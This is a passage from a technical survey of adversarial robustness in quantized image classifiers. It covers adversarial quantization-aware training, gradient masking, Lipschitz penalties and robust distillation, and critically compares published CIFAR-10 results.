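The update to $c$ depends only on activations that reach the limit. If the program treats rounding as the identity, an activation below $c$ passes through unchanged, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is 0. An activation above $c$ becomes $c$, so its derivative is 1.

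Training on attacked images can therefore change the limit at which the network clips activations. Suppose that an attack raises an activation from 5.2 to 8. With a limit of 6, the next layer receives 6 instead of 5.2, a change of 0.8 rather than 2.8. With a limit of 3, it receives 3 with or without the attack. The lower limit also halves the distance between 4-bit grid points, from 0.4 to 0.2. But the network can no longer distinguish activations above 3, which may reduce clean accuracy. The training loss in adversarial QAT reflects both this reduction and the protection against attacks, whereas the loss in vanilla QAT doesn't reflect the protection.

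### Which copy to attack

The training program keeps two versions of the network in memory and could craft adversarial examples on either. Li and colleagues crafted theirs on the quantized version, which an attacker will face.

Crafting adversarial examples on the full-precision copy gives exact gradients, but for a slightly different network from the quantized one. Fu and colleagues found that examples crafted at one precision often fail against the same adversarially trained network at another precision. Examples from the full-precision copy may therefore be too weak to improve the quantized network's robustness much. A cautious engineer could craft examples on both networks and keep whichever gives the higher loss on the quantized one, but this takes nearly twice the compute.

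The choice is easier when only the weights are quantized, because the gradient with respect to the image is exact and training uses the STE only to update the stored weights.

### What an inaccurate gradient does to training

With quantized activations, the STE affects both the weight update and the attack. Its crudeness seems to matter little for the weight update. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proved that a large class of more elaborate estimators trains a network in almost the same way as the STE, once the engineer adjusts the learning rate and initial weights. The paper found this adjustment unnecessary with Adam, a popular training algorithm that adapts its own learning rates.

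Their result concerns gradients with respect to weights and doesn't cover the gradient that an attack follows. An inaccurate attack gradient changes what the network learns. Write $L_{\text{worst}}$ for the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause and $L_{\text{found}}$ for the loss that the attack reaches. The attack can fall short but can't exceed the worst case, so

$$L_{\text{found}} = L_{\text{worst}} - G, \qquad G \ge 0.$$

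Training can lower $L_{\text{found}}$ by lowering $L_{\text{worst}}$, which makes the network more robust, or by raising $G$, which makes the attack weaker. Suppose the worst loss is 2.0 and the attack finds 1.5. An update that lowers the found loss to 1.0 looks like progress even if the worst loss is still 2.0.

Clipping can widen this gap. If activations are clipped at 6, an activation of 6.1 has a straight-through derivative of zero, so the attack gets no gradient through it, even though lowering it to 5.7 would change its rounded value. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* calls strong attacks crucial to effective adversarial training and gives this as a reason to develop better ones for 1-bit networks. A good score under the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness, because the network may have learned to defeat that attack in particular.

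### Results from three starting points

Li and colleagues ran adversarial QAT on ResNet20, starting from random, normally trained or adversarially trained weights. Each table cell gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, then under PGD at 8/255. The A32W32 row involves no rounding.

| Bit-width | Random start | Non-robust start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4W4 | 72.17 / 45.83 | 64.95 / 50.29 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
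| A6W6 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 77.62 / 47.57 |
| A8W8 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 77.41 / 47.36 |
| A32W32 | 76.30 / 46.83 | 70.65 / 41.25 | 77.46 / 46.34 |

Robust starting weights gave the best clean accuracy at every bit-width. At 4 bits, PTQ from robust weights already gave 76.16% clean accuracy and 47.84% accuracy under attack. The 60 extra epochs of adversarial QAT improved these scores by 0.02 and 0.64 points. Sampling error alone is about half a point for a score near 48% on 10,000 images, so the 0.64-point gain could be due to chance.

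When training started from random weights, rounding to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy by four points and accuracy under attack by one point, compared with the same training at full precision. Adversarial QAT can evidently produce robustness in a network that starts with none.

Starting from normally trained weights worked less well than starting from random ones, even without rounding. Part of the reason may be that the normally trained network was then trained on adversarial examples for only 60 epochs, compared with 200 for the randomly initialised one. The comparison can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the training time.

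Quantization may also make it harder to start adversarial training late. Galloway and colleagues described a trade-off in timing for binary networks. If a strong attack is introduced too early, the network may never learn to classify clean images, but later in training the stored weights have moved far from zero and rarely change sign. A small update can flip the binary value of a stored weight of 0.05 from +1 to −1, while a weight of 0.9 needs many updates in the same direction.

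They saw this problem on MNIST when they used FGSM training for the last five of 15 epochs. Their largest binary network with a learned scaling factor then scored 41% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, while the full-precision network scored 70%. The plain binary network's score fell from 78% to 58% after adversarial training, although gradient masking had probably inflated the 78%.

Two of the bit-width trends that Li and colleagues report are poorly supported. They conclude that a moderate bit-width is best for robust starting weights, but accuracy under attack rose steadily as the bit-width fell to 4, the lowest at which training converged. They also conclude that fewer bits bring more robustness for non-robust starting weights, but only the 50.29% figure supports this.

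### The 50.29% result

The 4-bit network from non-robust weights has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest accuracy under attack. The 6- and 8-bit versions from the same weights scored about 37% under attack, and the full-precision version scored 41.25%.

The result looks even stranger as a share of the images each network classifies correctly. Under PGD, the 4-bit network still classified 77% of those images correctly, compared with 55% for its 6- and 8-bit counterparts and between 58% and 64% for every other network in the table. If the 4-bit network's share had also been 55%, its accuracy under PGD would have been about 36%.

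Gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation, since Li and colleagues tested these networks only with PGD. But 4-bit rounding alone can't explain the jump, because the two other 4-bit networks don't show one. Something specific to this training run would have to be responsible, such as badly scaled class scores or unusual clipping limits. A recording error is also possible.

A transfer attack would be an easy first test. If adversarial images crafted on the 6-bit network lower the 4-bit network's accuracy well below 50.29%, then PGD run directly on the 4-bit network missed adversarial examples. The next step would be AutoAttack, with straight-through gradients for its three gradient-based attacks, followed by PGD with rescaled class scores. A sample of the images would be enough for these tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack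 on 1,024 validation images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to tell 50% from 37%. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the result is due to chance.

Gupta and Ajanthan ran this kind of test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with binary weights, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Full precision | Binary weights |
|---|---|---|
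| PGD | 48.73% | 41.34% |
| APGD with the DLR loss | 49.00% | 40.85% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack | 48.43% | 40.69% |
| PGD, scores rescaled for sensitivity | 48.54% | 40.67% |
| Square Attack | 54.05% | 46.67% |

The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and needs many more steps than PGD. No attack lowered the binary network's accuracy by as much as one point below the PGD result, which makes that result much more credible than the 50.29%. But rescaling only helps if the attacker chooses the factor well. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the binary network's scores by 0.1, PGD became weaker and left the network with 54.22% accuracy.

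### The cost of training

With the seven extra passes of PGD-7, each batch takes eight gradient passes instead of one. (Li and colleagues describe this as a sevenfold overhead, which counts only the added passes.)

The table applies this calculation to four ways of producing a 4-bit network. The epoch counts are illustrative, based on 200 epochs for training any network from scratch and 60 for fine-tuning, as in Li and colleagues' QAT runs. Compute is measured in epochs of ordinary training, excluding PTQ calibration and the simulation of rounding. Li and colleagues measured the accuracies.

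| Route | Cost | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust full-precision training, then PTQ | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 76.16% | 47.84% |
| Adversarial QAT from random weights | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 72.17% | 45.83% |
| Robust full-precision training, then adversarial QAT | 260 × 8 = 2,080 | 76.18% | 48.48% |
| Normal training, then adversarial QAT | 200 + 60 × 8 = 680 | 64.95% | 50.29% |

For the same computation, robust training followed by PTQ beat adversarial QAT from random weights by four points on clean images and two under attack. Adding adversarial QAT to the robust network took 30% more computation and gained almost nothing. Starting adversarial QAT from a normally trained network took much less computation, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, and the resulting network's robustness is in doubt.

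PTQ has a bigger advantage when a company wants 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions for different devices. The company can train one robust network and round it three times for a total of 1,600 units. Adversarial QAT from random weights needs a new run for each version, or 4,800 units in total. Training one robust network and fine-tuning it three times takes 3,040 units.

This comparison depends on the PTQ method. Li and colleagues used PWLQ, which has unevenly spaced grid points. In earlier work by Song and colleagues, an evenly spaced grid ruined adversarially trained networks at 3 bits. Adversarial QAT may therefore be worth the extra training if the hardware supports only even grids.

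Using fewer attack steps would reduce the compute needed for every adversarial route. Training with a single-step attack takes two gradient passes per batch, so 200 epochs would take 400 units instead of 1,600. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested such methods with AutoAttack on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a single-step method called R-FGSM scored 43.17% and two-step PGD scored 42.97%. At 12/255, R-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while two-step PGD scored 28.63% and N-FGSM, another single-step method, scored 30.32%.

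R-FGSM probably collapsed because the network learned to make the single-step attack ineffective, which is the growth of $G$ described above. This happened even with exact gradients, and straight-through gradients could make such a collapse more likely, so a single-step method that works at full precision may not be safe for QAT.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), which mainly proposes QADT-R, a defence against adversarial patches, reports a clearer advantage for QAT. With PGD-7 training and a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, its QAT network scored 68.6% under PGD-20 and its PTQ network 62.85%. But the attack was probably too weak for this difference to mean much. The paper's QAT network without adversarial training still scored 52.64%, whereas comparable networks in other studies score almost zero, and its adversarially trained full-precision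 network lost less than four points under attack.

### Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) compressed a trained network and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for only three epochs, compared with 20 for full adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

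| Original network | Rounded only | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 88.23 / 0.09 | 90.75 / 0.01 | 84.21 / 60.03 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.64 / 58.08 | 90.75 / 3.98 | 84.31 / 57.23 |

The normally trained network's robustness rose from almost zero to 60.03% in three epochs, slightly above the 57.22% of a fully adversarially trained network at full precision. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while fine-tuning the compressed network took about 10. The 10 minutes exclude the normal training that has to come first, which is quick. If the adversarial training used 20 PGD steps, as the paper's other attacks did, 20 epochs of normal training would add only about six minutes.

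For the adversarially trained network, the extra adversarial training slightly lowered both scores, so plain PTQ was again the better choice. Just three epochs of clean fine-tuning removed nearly all of its robustness, a loss that Li and colleagues reported after 60 epochs.

The success of training from normal weights conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. Their 8-bit network, which also started from normal weights, reached only 67.23% on clean images and 36.89% under attack, after 20 times as many epochs. ResNet-18 is far larger than ResNet20, and adversarial training benefits from capacity, so size could explain much of the difference. The attack may also explain some of it. Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-18 scored 48.73% under PGD at the same budget, so the 57.22% looks high.

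Thorsteinsson and colleagues also tested larger networks, a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. They left out Square Attack, which would have been a useful check for gradient masking. The table compares the networks' accuracy under attack after full adversarial training at full precision with their accuracy after 8-bit PTQ and three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, starting from normally trained weights.

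| Dataset | Wide ResNet, full | Wide ResNet, 8-bit | ViT, full | ViT, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.24% | 92.43% | 77.06% | 74.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.44% | 11.25% | 24.22% | 22.10% |
| SVHN | 38.37% | 38.76% | 21.38% | 27.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.99% | 20.77% | 13.77% | 16.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.09% | 4.09% | 3.83% | 4.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.36% | 0.41% | 0.35% | 0.36% |

The 8-bit networks match or beat the full-precision ones in most rows, but the full-precision networks are a weak baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained Wide ResNet scored 9.44%, while a much smaller network had scored 82.51% in their earlier experiments. Random guessing would score 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These results show that short fine-tuning can match a weak adversarial training run, but not whether it can match a good one.

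The exact figures are also uncertain. The main results give the normally trained Wide ResNet 86.48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the appendix, presented as the complete results, gives 68.63%. In both, the 8-bit Wide ResNet scored slightly higher under attack than the full-precision one.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues suggest that three epochs were too few for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But 20 epochs at full precision did no better, while pruning, another compression method they tested, did. Pruning removes the parts of a network with the smallest weights. A Wide ResNet with 80% of its weights pruned reached 9.75% on Tiny ImageNet after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 0.41% for the 8-bit version. The pruned network had already scored 5.69% after clean fine-tuning, and the experiment does not show why.

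### Very low bit-widths

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained networks that collapsed at 3 bits were quantized only after training. Adversarial QAT exposes the network to adversarial examples and rounding at the same time, so the weights can adapt to the rounding.

Gupta and Ajanthan's results suggest that adversarial training during quantization-aware training works even with 1-bit weights. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 with three methods for binarizing the weights. Under the most damaging attack on each, the three networks' accuracies were 39.34%, 40.67% and 42.14%, about five to eight points below the full-precision network's 47.17%. Song and colleagues instead rounded the weights of an adversarially trained network to 3 bits after training, and it correctly classified only 19.84% of clean images. The studies used different networks, but the difference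 is large enough to suggest that the timing of the rounding matters.

Both of those studies left activations at full precision. When Li and colleagues reduced weights and activations to 2 bits, adversarial QAT failed to converge from any starting point. Vanilla 2-bit QAT from random weights did converge and reached 86.99% clean accuracy, so quantization alone did not prevent training. The adversarial examples made the task too hard, either because the 2-bit network lacked the capacity to resist them or because the straight-through gradients were too poor. Fu and colleagues also found that robust accuracy fell notably when they trained and attacked a network at the same low precision.

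Larger networks seem to handle adversarial QAT better. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that at 4 bits it worked on ResNet-18 but failed completely on an eight-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST. At 8 bits, both networks trained successfully, but QAT gave slightly lower robustness than PTQ followed by adversarial fine-tuning (55.38% against 57.23% on CIFAR-10).

Galloway and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST when they trained adversarially with 40-step PGD. The table shows accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 for binary networks with a learned scaling factor.

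| Filters in the first layer | Full precision | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80.2% | 67% |
| 128 | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| 256 | 85% | 85.6% |

Under FGSM, the smallest binary network trailed its full-precision counterpart by 13 points, while the largest matched its own counterpart. FGSM is a weak attack, so these scores may overstate the networks' robustness. Still, they suggest that a network with very few bits may have to be wider to be robust, which would use up some of the memory that quantization saves.

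## Lipschitz penalties and distillation from a robust teacher

Training on PGD-7 examples takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training, so researchers have looked for ways to make quantized networks robust without running an attack at every step. Some add a penalty to the loss that limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. Others use distillation, training the quantized network to copy a full-precision network that is already robust. In the main experiments on each method, the penalty alone gave almost no protection from PGD, but it seemed to help networks that also trained on adversarial examples. Distillation worked well only when the quantized network started from robust weights, and at 4 bits it did slightly worse than rounding such weights with PTQ.

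### Why layer constants multiply

Lin and colleagues blamed the weakness of quantized networks on perturbations that grow from layer to layer. Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to stop the growth by controlling each layer's Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$, this is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le k\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A layer with a constant of 1.2 can enlarge a change by at most 20%, and a layer with a constant of 1 or less can't enlarge it at all.

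If the first layer turns a change of size $d$ into at most $k_1 d$, the second turns that into at most $k_2 k_1 d$. For a network with layers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, the constants multiply:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_i).$$

The Wide ResNet that Lin and colleagues used has 28 layers. If each layer had a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the product would be about 165. The network's true constant may be much smaller, because the change that one layer amplifies most is usually not the one that the next layer amplifies most. But *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. The practical alternative is to control each layer's constant separately.

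Residual networks need one more adjustment because they add a block's input to its output. A block that computes $x + g(x)$ can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if $g$ has a constant of 1. Lin and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average of $x$ and $g(x)$, which has a constant of at most 1.

### The orthogonality penalty

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. Computing this factor for every layer during training takes too much time, so Lin and colleagues push the rows of $W$ to be orthogonal and have length 1.

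Length alone isn't enough. If both rows of a small matrix are (1, 0), the input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), which is 41% longer. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), every input keeps its length. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^{T}W_l - I\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Strictly, $W^TW = I$ describes orthogonal columns, and orthogonal rows would need $WW^T = I$. If the norm is the usual sum of squared entries, the two penalties differ only by a constant, so they train the network identically.)

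The penalty doesn't guarantee that a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For a convolution, it treats each filter as one row of a matrix. But a 3 by 3 filter slides over the image, so each pixel enters the calculation up to nine times, and a convolution with orthogonal rows can still triple the size of a change in the input. The penalty also leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales the activations and can also enlarge changes.

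Rounding has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical activations can round to values one step apart. Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that even the tiny rounding errors of ordinary floating-point arithmetic break the Lipschitz property, and bounds those errors separately. For a quantizer with step $\Delta$, rounding can add at most $\Delta$ to the distance between two activations within the quantizer's range. At 8 bits, $\Delta$ is small relative to that range, but a 1-bit quantizer has only one step, which spans the entire range. Defensive Quantization at 1 bit therefore works only if few activations cross the midpoint, which the theory can't guarantee.

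### Steady accuracy under FGSM

Lin and colleagues trained their Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images with penalties of different strengths and rounded only the activations. The table gives percent accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Full precision | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.0003 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
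| 0.0006 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

With the strongest penalty in the table, accuracy stays near 50% from 5 bits down to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes quantized networks more robust than full-precision ones. This holds at every bit-width with the strongest penalty, but only at 1 and 2 bits with the middle one and only at 1 bit with the weakest. Most of the improvement over an ordinary full-precision network comes from the penalty, which adds 9.8 points at full precision. Rounding then adds between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

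The strongest penalty also raised the 1-bit network's accuracy on clean images from 42.0% to 95.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute such gains to a narrower range of activations, which leaves less to clip. To test this, they trained 4-bit networks that clipped activations at either 1 or 6. Ordinary quantized networks lost 0.92 points of accuracy with the tighter limit, while the penalised networks scored about 95.1% with either.

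### PGD and transferred examples

FGSM was too weak to measure the network's robustness, with or without the penalty. The next table shows percent accuracy at 8/255 under stronger tests. Lin and colleagues crafted the transferred examples on a separately trained VGG-16. R+FGSM training uses single-step attacks with a random first move.

| Training | Clean | Direct FGSM | Direct PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
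|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Normal, with penalty | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 59 | 50 |
| R+FGSM | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 89 | 91 |
| R+FGSM, with penalty | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 91 | 92 |
| PGD | 86.6 | 46 | 44 | 83 | 83 |
| PGD, with penalty | 87.5 | 53 | 50 | 86 | 86 |

Without adversarial training, the penalised network scores only 4% under PGD. One reason may be that the penalty limits growth in the L2 norm, while the attacker can change every pixel value by 8/255. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is an L2 distance of $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 could then lose a lead of about 2.5 between two class scores, so limiting growth protects only images whose correct class leads by more than that.

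For the normally trained network, the results in Lin and colleagues' table contradict their claim that their method consistently improves black-box robustness. At 8/255, adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 4 points under transferred FGSM and by 14 under transferred PGD. Accuracy also fell under both attacks at 2/255. At 16/255, it rose under FGSM but fell from 42% to 27% under PGD. The claim holds for the adversarially trained networks and for normal training on SVHN, where accuracy under transferred PGD at 8/255 rose from 58% to 60%.

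The increase from 44% to 50% under direct PGD is the best evidence for the penalty, but the networks compared also seem to differ in precision. Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations in the penalised networks, while the others appear to be at full precision, since the figures for normal training match those of the full-precision network in the FGSM experiment. Testing a full-precision network with both PGD training and the penalty would show how much the penalty contributes. The FGSM results suggest that it contributes most of the gain.

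The 50% is also uncertain because PGD relied on a straight-through gradient for the 1-bit activations, where Bernhard and colleagues found severe gradient masking. The masking is probably milder here, since PGD lowered the normally trained 1-bit network's accuracy to 4%, but a gradient-free attack on the adversarially trained network would be a better check.

Rounding the weights as well would partly undo the penalty's effect. With a rounding error of 0.3, the limit that Song and colleagues set for most layers, a layer's Lipschitz constant could rise from 1 to 1.3, and the product over 28 such layers could reach about 1,550. An engineer who wants 4-bit weights would need to apply the penalty to the rounded weights, or at least check the constants again after rounding.

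### Other ways to limit sensitivity

*Gradient $\ell_1$ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) applies a similar idea to rounding errors instead of attacks. If rounding moves each value by at most half a step ($\frac{\Delta}{2}$), the loss rises by at most about $\frac{\Delta}{2}$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Penalizing that sum therefore makes a network easier to quantize, and the paper reports good performance after ordinary PTQ at various bit-widths. The bound for an L-infinity attack has the same form, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\frac{\Delta}{2}$ and the gradients taken with respect to the pixels. But a network can be insensitive to changes in its weights and still be sensitive to changes in its input, so good accuracy after rounding doesn't imply robustness to attack.

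Researchers have more recently looked for ways to control the constant more exactly or with less computation. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) estimates it with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues using simple sums of its entries, and tests the resulting networks for gradient masking. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* finds that its method makes small networks more robust to PGD, though on simple tabular and synthetic data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of research, covers networks designed to have a known constant. A network built from standard layers other than attention usually has a constant too, but its value after training is unknown, even with a penalty such as the one in Defensive Quantization, which probably lowers it.

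### Copying a robust teacher's features

The distillation method that Li and colleagues tested comes from Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*. A robust teacher network and the student both process the same clean images. The student then learns to match the teacher's features, meaning the activations just before the final layer that produces the class scores. Write $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the student's and teacher's features and $S_\theta(x)$ for the student's class scores. The student's weights $\theta$ minimise the average over the training data of

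$$\lambda\, L_{CE}\big(S_\theta(x), y\big) + L_R\big(g_S(x),\, g_T(x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far apart the student's and teacher's features are. On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the feature vectors but not their lengths. The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct labels, with a small weight $\lambda$. This weight can't be zero, because the feature term gives the student's final layer no gradient. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so the only extra work is one forward pass through the teacher for each batch.

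At full precision, distillation from a robust teacher can give a student nearly as much robustness as adversarial training. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 from a smaller ResNet18 teacher and attacked it with 50 steps of APGD at 8/255, restarted ten times. The student scored 80.32% on clean images and 48.67% under attack, compared with 85.50% and 48.38% after standard adversarial training. The student took 32 minutes to train and the standard run took about 30 hours, but without several general speed improvements. With those improvements, adversarial training took 193 minutes and scored slightly higher on both measures. Including the time to train the teacher, distillation was on average 2.7 times faster than this improved version.

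Matching features worked much better than matching outputs, the more traditional form of distillation. With an L2 budget of 1.0 and a ResNet18 teacher, the ResNet50 student had 46.18% accuracy under attack after feature matching and 2.83% after output matching. The output-matched student had at first looked fairly robust because Vaishnavi and colleagues divided its class scores by 30 before the softmax during training but not during the attack, which left the scores large enough to make the gradient vanish. Restoring the division revealed the weakness, much as rescaling the scores did for the binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked.

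A student much simpler than its teacher also gains less robustness from distillation. With a ResNet50 teacher and the same L2 budget, accuracy under attack was 47.54% for a ResNet50 student, 40.56% for a ResNet18 and 23.74% for a VGG11. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks find the teacher's robust features harder to learn. A quantized student might have similar trouble if fewer bits reduce its capacity.

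### Quantized students and their starting weights

Li and colleagues used an adversarially trained full-precision ResNet20 as the teacher and quantized versions of the same architecture as students. The teacher scored 77.06% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.43% under PGD at 8/255. Each cell gives the student's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under the same attack.

| Bit-width | Random start | Non-robust start | Robust start |
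|---|---|---|---|
| A3W3 | 72.93 / 29.93 | 67.83 / 16.97 | Did not converge |
| A4W4 | 74.21 / 34.58 | 69.98 / 19.40 | 74.40 / 45.10 |
| A6W6 | 74.62 / 35.66 | 69.90 / 18.71 | 76.41 / 48.50 |
| A8W8 | 74.26 / 34.75 | 70.23 / 18.52 | 76.72 / 48.16 |
| A32W32 | 72.18 / 40.66 | 71.55 / 31.64 | 76.71 / 47.87 |

At 4 bits, the random and robust starts gave almost the same clean accuracy, but the robust start gave 10.5 points higher accuracy under attack. The non-robust start had the lowest accuracy under attack, at 19.40%.

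The starting weights matter so much because the student sees only clean images. Suppose an attack adds $\delta$ to an image $x$. By the triangle inequality, the change in the student's features is at most the sum of three distances:

$$\|g_S(x{+}\delta) - g_T(x{+}\delta)\| + \|g_T(x{+}\delta) - g_T(x)\| + \|g_T(x) - g_S(x)\|.$$

The last distance is the mismatch between teacher and student on the clean image, which distillation reduces directly. The middle one is how far the attack moves the teacher's features, and the teacher's adversarial training should keep this small. The first is the mismatch on the attacked image. Nothing in the loss controls it, and two networks that produce the same features for every training image can produce very different ones when the pixels change by a few levels.

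A student that starts from robust weights already resembles the teacher on attacked images. The teacher and the robust starting network have identical scores, so they are apparently the same network, and the student begins as a rounded copy of its teacher. Distillation then mostly has to preserve that resemblance. A normally trained student can instead learn to match the teacher's features on clean images by recombining the faint, easily reversed signals it already relies on. A randomly initialized student does not start out relying on those signals. Its longer training may also explain part of its lead over the student that starts from non-robust weights.

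Adversarial QAT depends less on robust initial weights than distillation does because it trains on attacked images. Starting from random weights at 4 bits, it scored 11 points higher than distillation under PGD.

Li and colleagues attribute the small loss of robustness at lower bit-widths to reduced capacity. That is plausible for the robust start, but it doesn't explain the other two columns. From non-robust weights, accuracy under attack fell from 31.64% at full precision to 18.52% at 8 bits, then barely changed down to 4 bits. Since the 4-bit grid is 17 times as coarse as the 8-bit one, rounding error should have lowered accuracy mostly between 8 and 4 bits. A more likely cause is something that all the quantized runs share, such as the learned clipping limits in PACT.

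### Distilling with 500 images

Collecting or storing a full training set can be difficult, so Li and colleagues also distilled from robust weights with 10% and 1% of the data. With 1%, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, the 4-bit student scored 43.42% under PGD, less than two points below the result with all the data. Its clean accuracy fell more, from 74.40% to 66.89%, but clean accuracy didn't fall at 6 and 8 bits.

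So few images could hardly teach a network to be robust from scratch, so the student must have inherited most of its robustness. PTQ is therefore the natural comparison, because it starts from the same weights and needs about as few images. At 4 bits, PTQ beat distillation by 1.76 points on clean images and 2.74 under PGD, even when distillation used the entire training set. The two methods used different quantization grids, which may explain some of the difference.

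At 8 bits, distillation with all the data gave 1.58 points higher accuracy than PTQ under PGD and 0.23 points lower accuracy on clean images. Distillation raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by almost as much (1.44 points), so the gain at 8 bits probably comes from the extra training and has little to do with quantization. Distillation takes roughly as much computation as 80 epochs of ordinary training, compared with 480 for adversarial QAT.

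### Putting attacks back into distillation

If the student needs to agree with the teacher on attacked images, training can include those images. Goldblum and colleagues did this in adversarially robust distillation, which puts adversarial examples into the part of the loss that compares student and teacher, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. The training program then has to attack the student for every batch, so the method loses most of the savings in computation. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on. It also describes an earlier method, B-MTARD, in which two complementary teachers improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

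A newer method, from *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), creates two perturbed versions of each image. One is an attack on the student. The other keeps the teacher's loss no higher than on the clean image, so the student also trains on nearby images that the teacher handles well. The paper reports consistent gains over strong distillation methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under direct and transferred attacks.

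A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) traces this to examples that fool the student but not the teacher. When the teacher remains very confident on such examples, its guidance makes the student's training less stable. The paper proposes weighting each example according to whether it also fools the teacher.

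This could be a particular problem for quantized students, since adversarial examples crafted at one precision often fail at another. A 4-bit student and its full-precision teacher might classify many attacked images differently even with nearly identical weights. *David and Goliath* (2024), which tested defences designed for full-precision networks on quantized networks for microcontrollers, calls for training methods that reduce this kind of gradient mismatch. One such method could be to weight examples by how well they transfer. To test it, a researcher could repeat the 4-bit experiment from random weights and see whether accuracy under attack rises from 34.58% towards the 45.83% of adversarial QAT.

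## Attacks that transfer between precisions, and defences that vary the precision

An adversarial example crafted on a network at one bit-width often fails against the same network at another. Some defences exploit this by combining networks of several bit-widths or switching between them at random. But transfer is much weaker for some attacks than for others, and these defences assume that the attacker won't craft examples on all the bit-widths at once.

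### Why an example may fail at another bit-width

Each bit-width has its own grid, so the midpoints at which rounding switches from one value to the next also differ. On the 4-bit grid from 0 to 6, an attack that raises an activation from 1.38 to 1.43 moves its rounded value from 1.2 to 1.6. On the 3-bit grid over the same range, both values round to 1.71, so the change does not reach the next layer. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* calls this the quantization shift phenomenon and describes a similar effect when rounding changes the weights.

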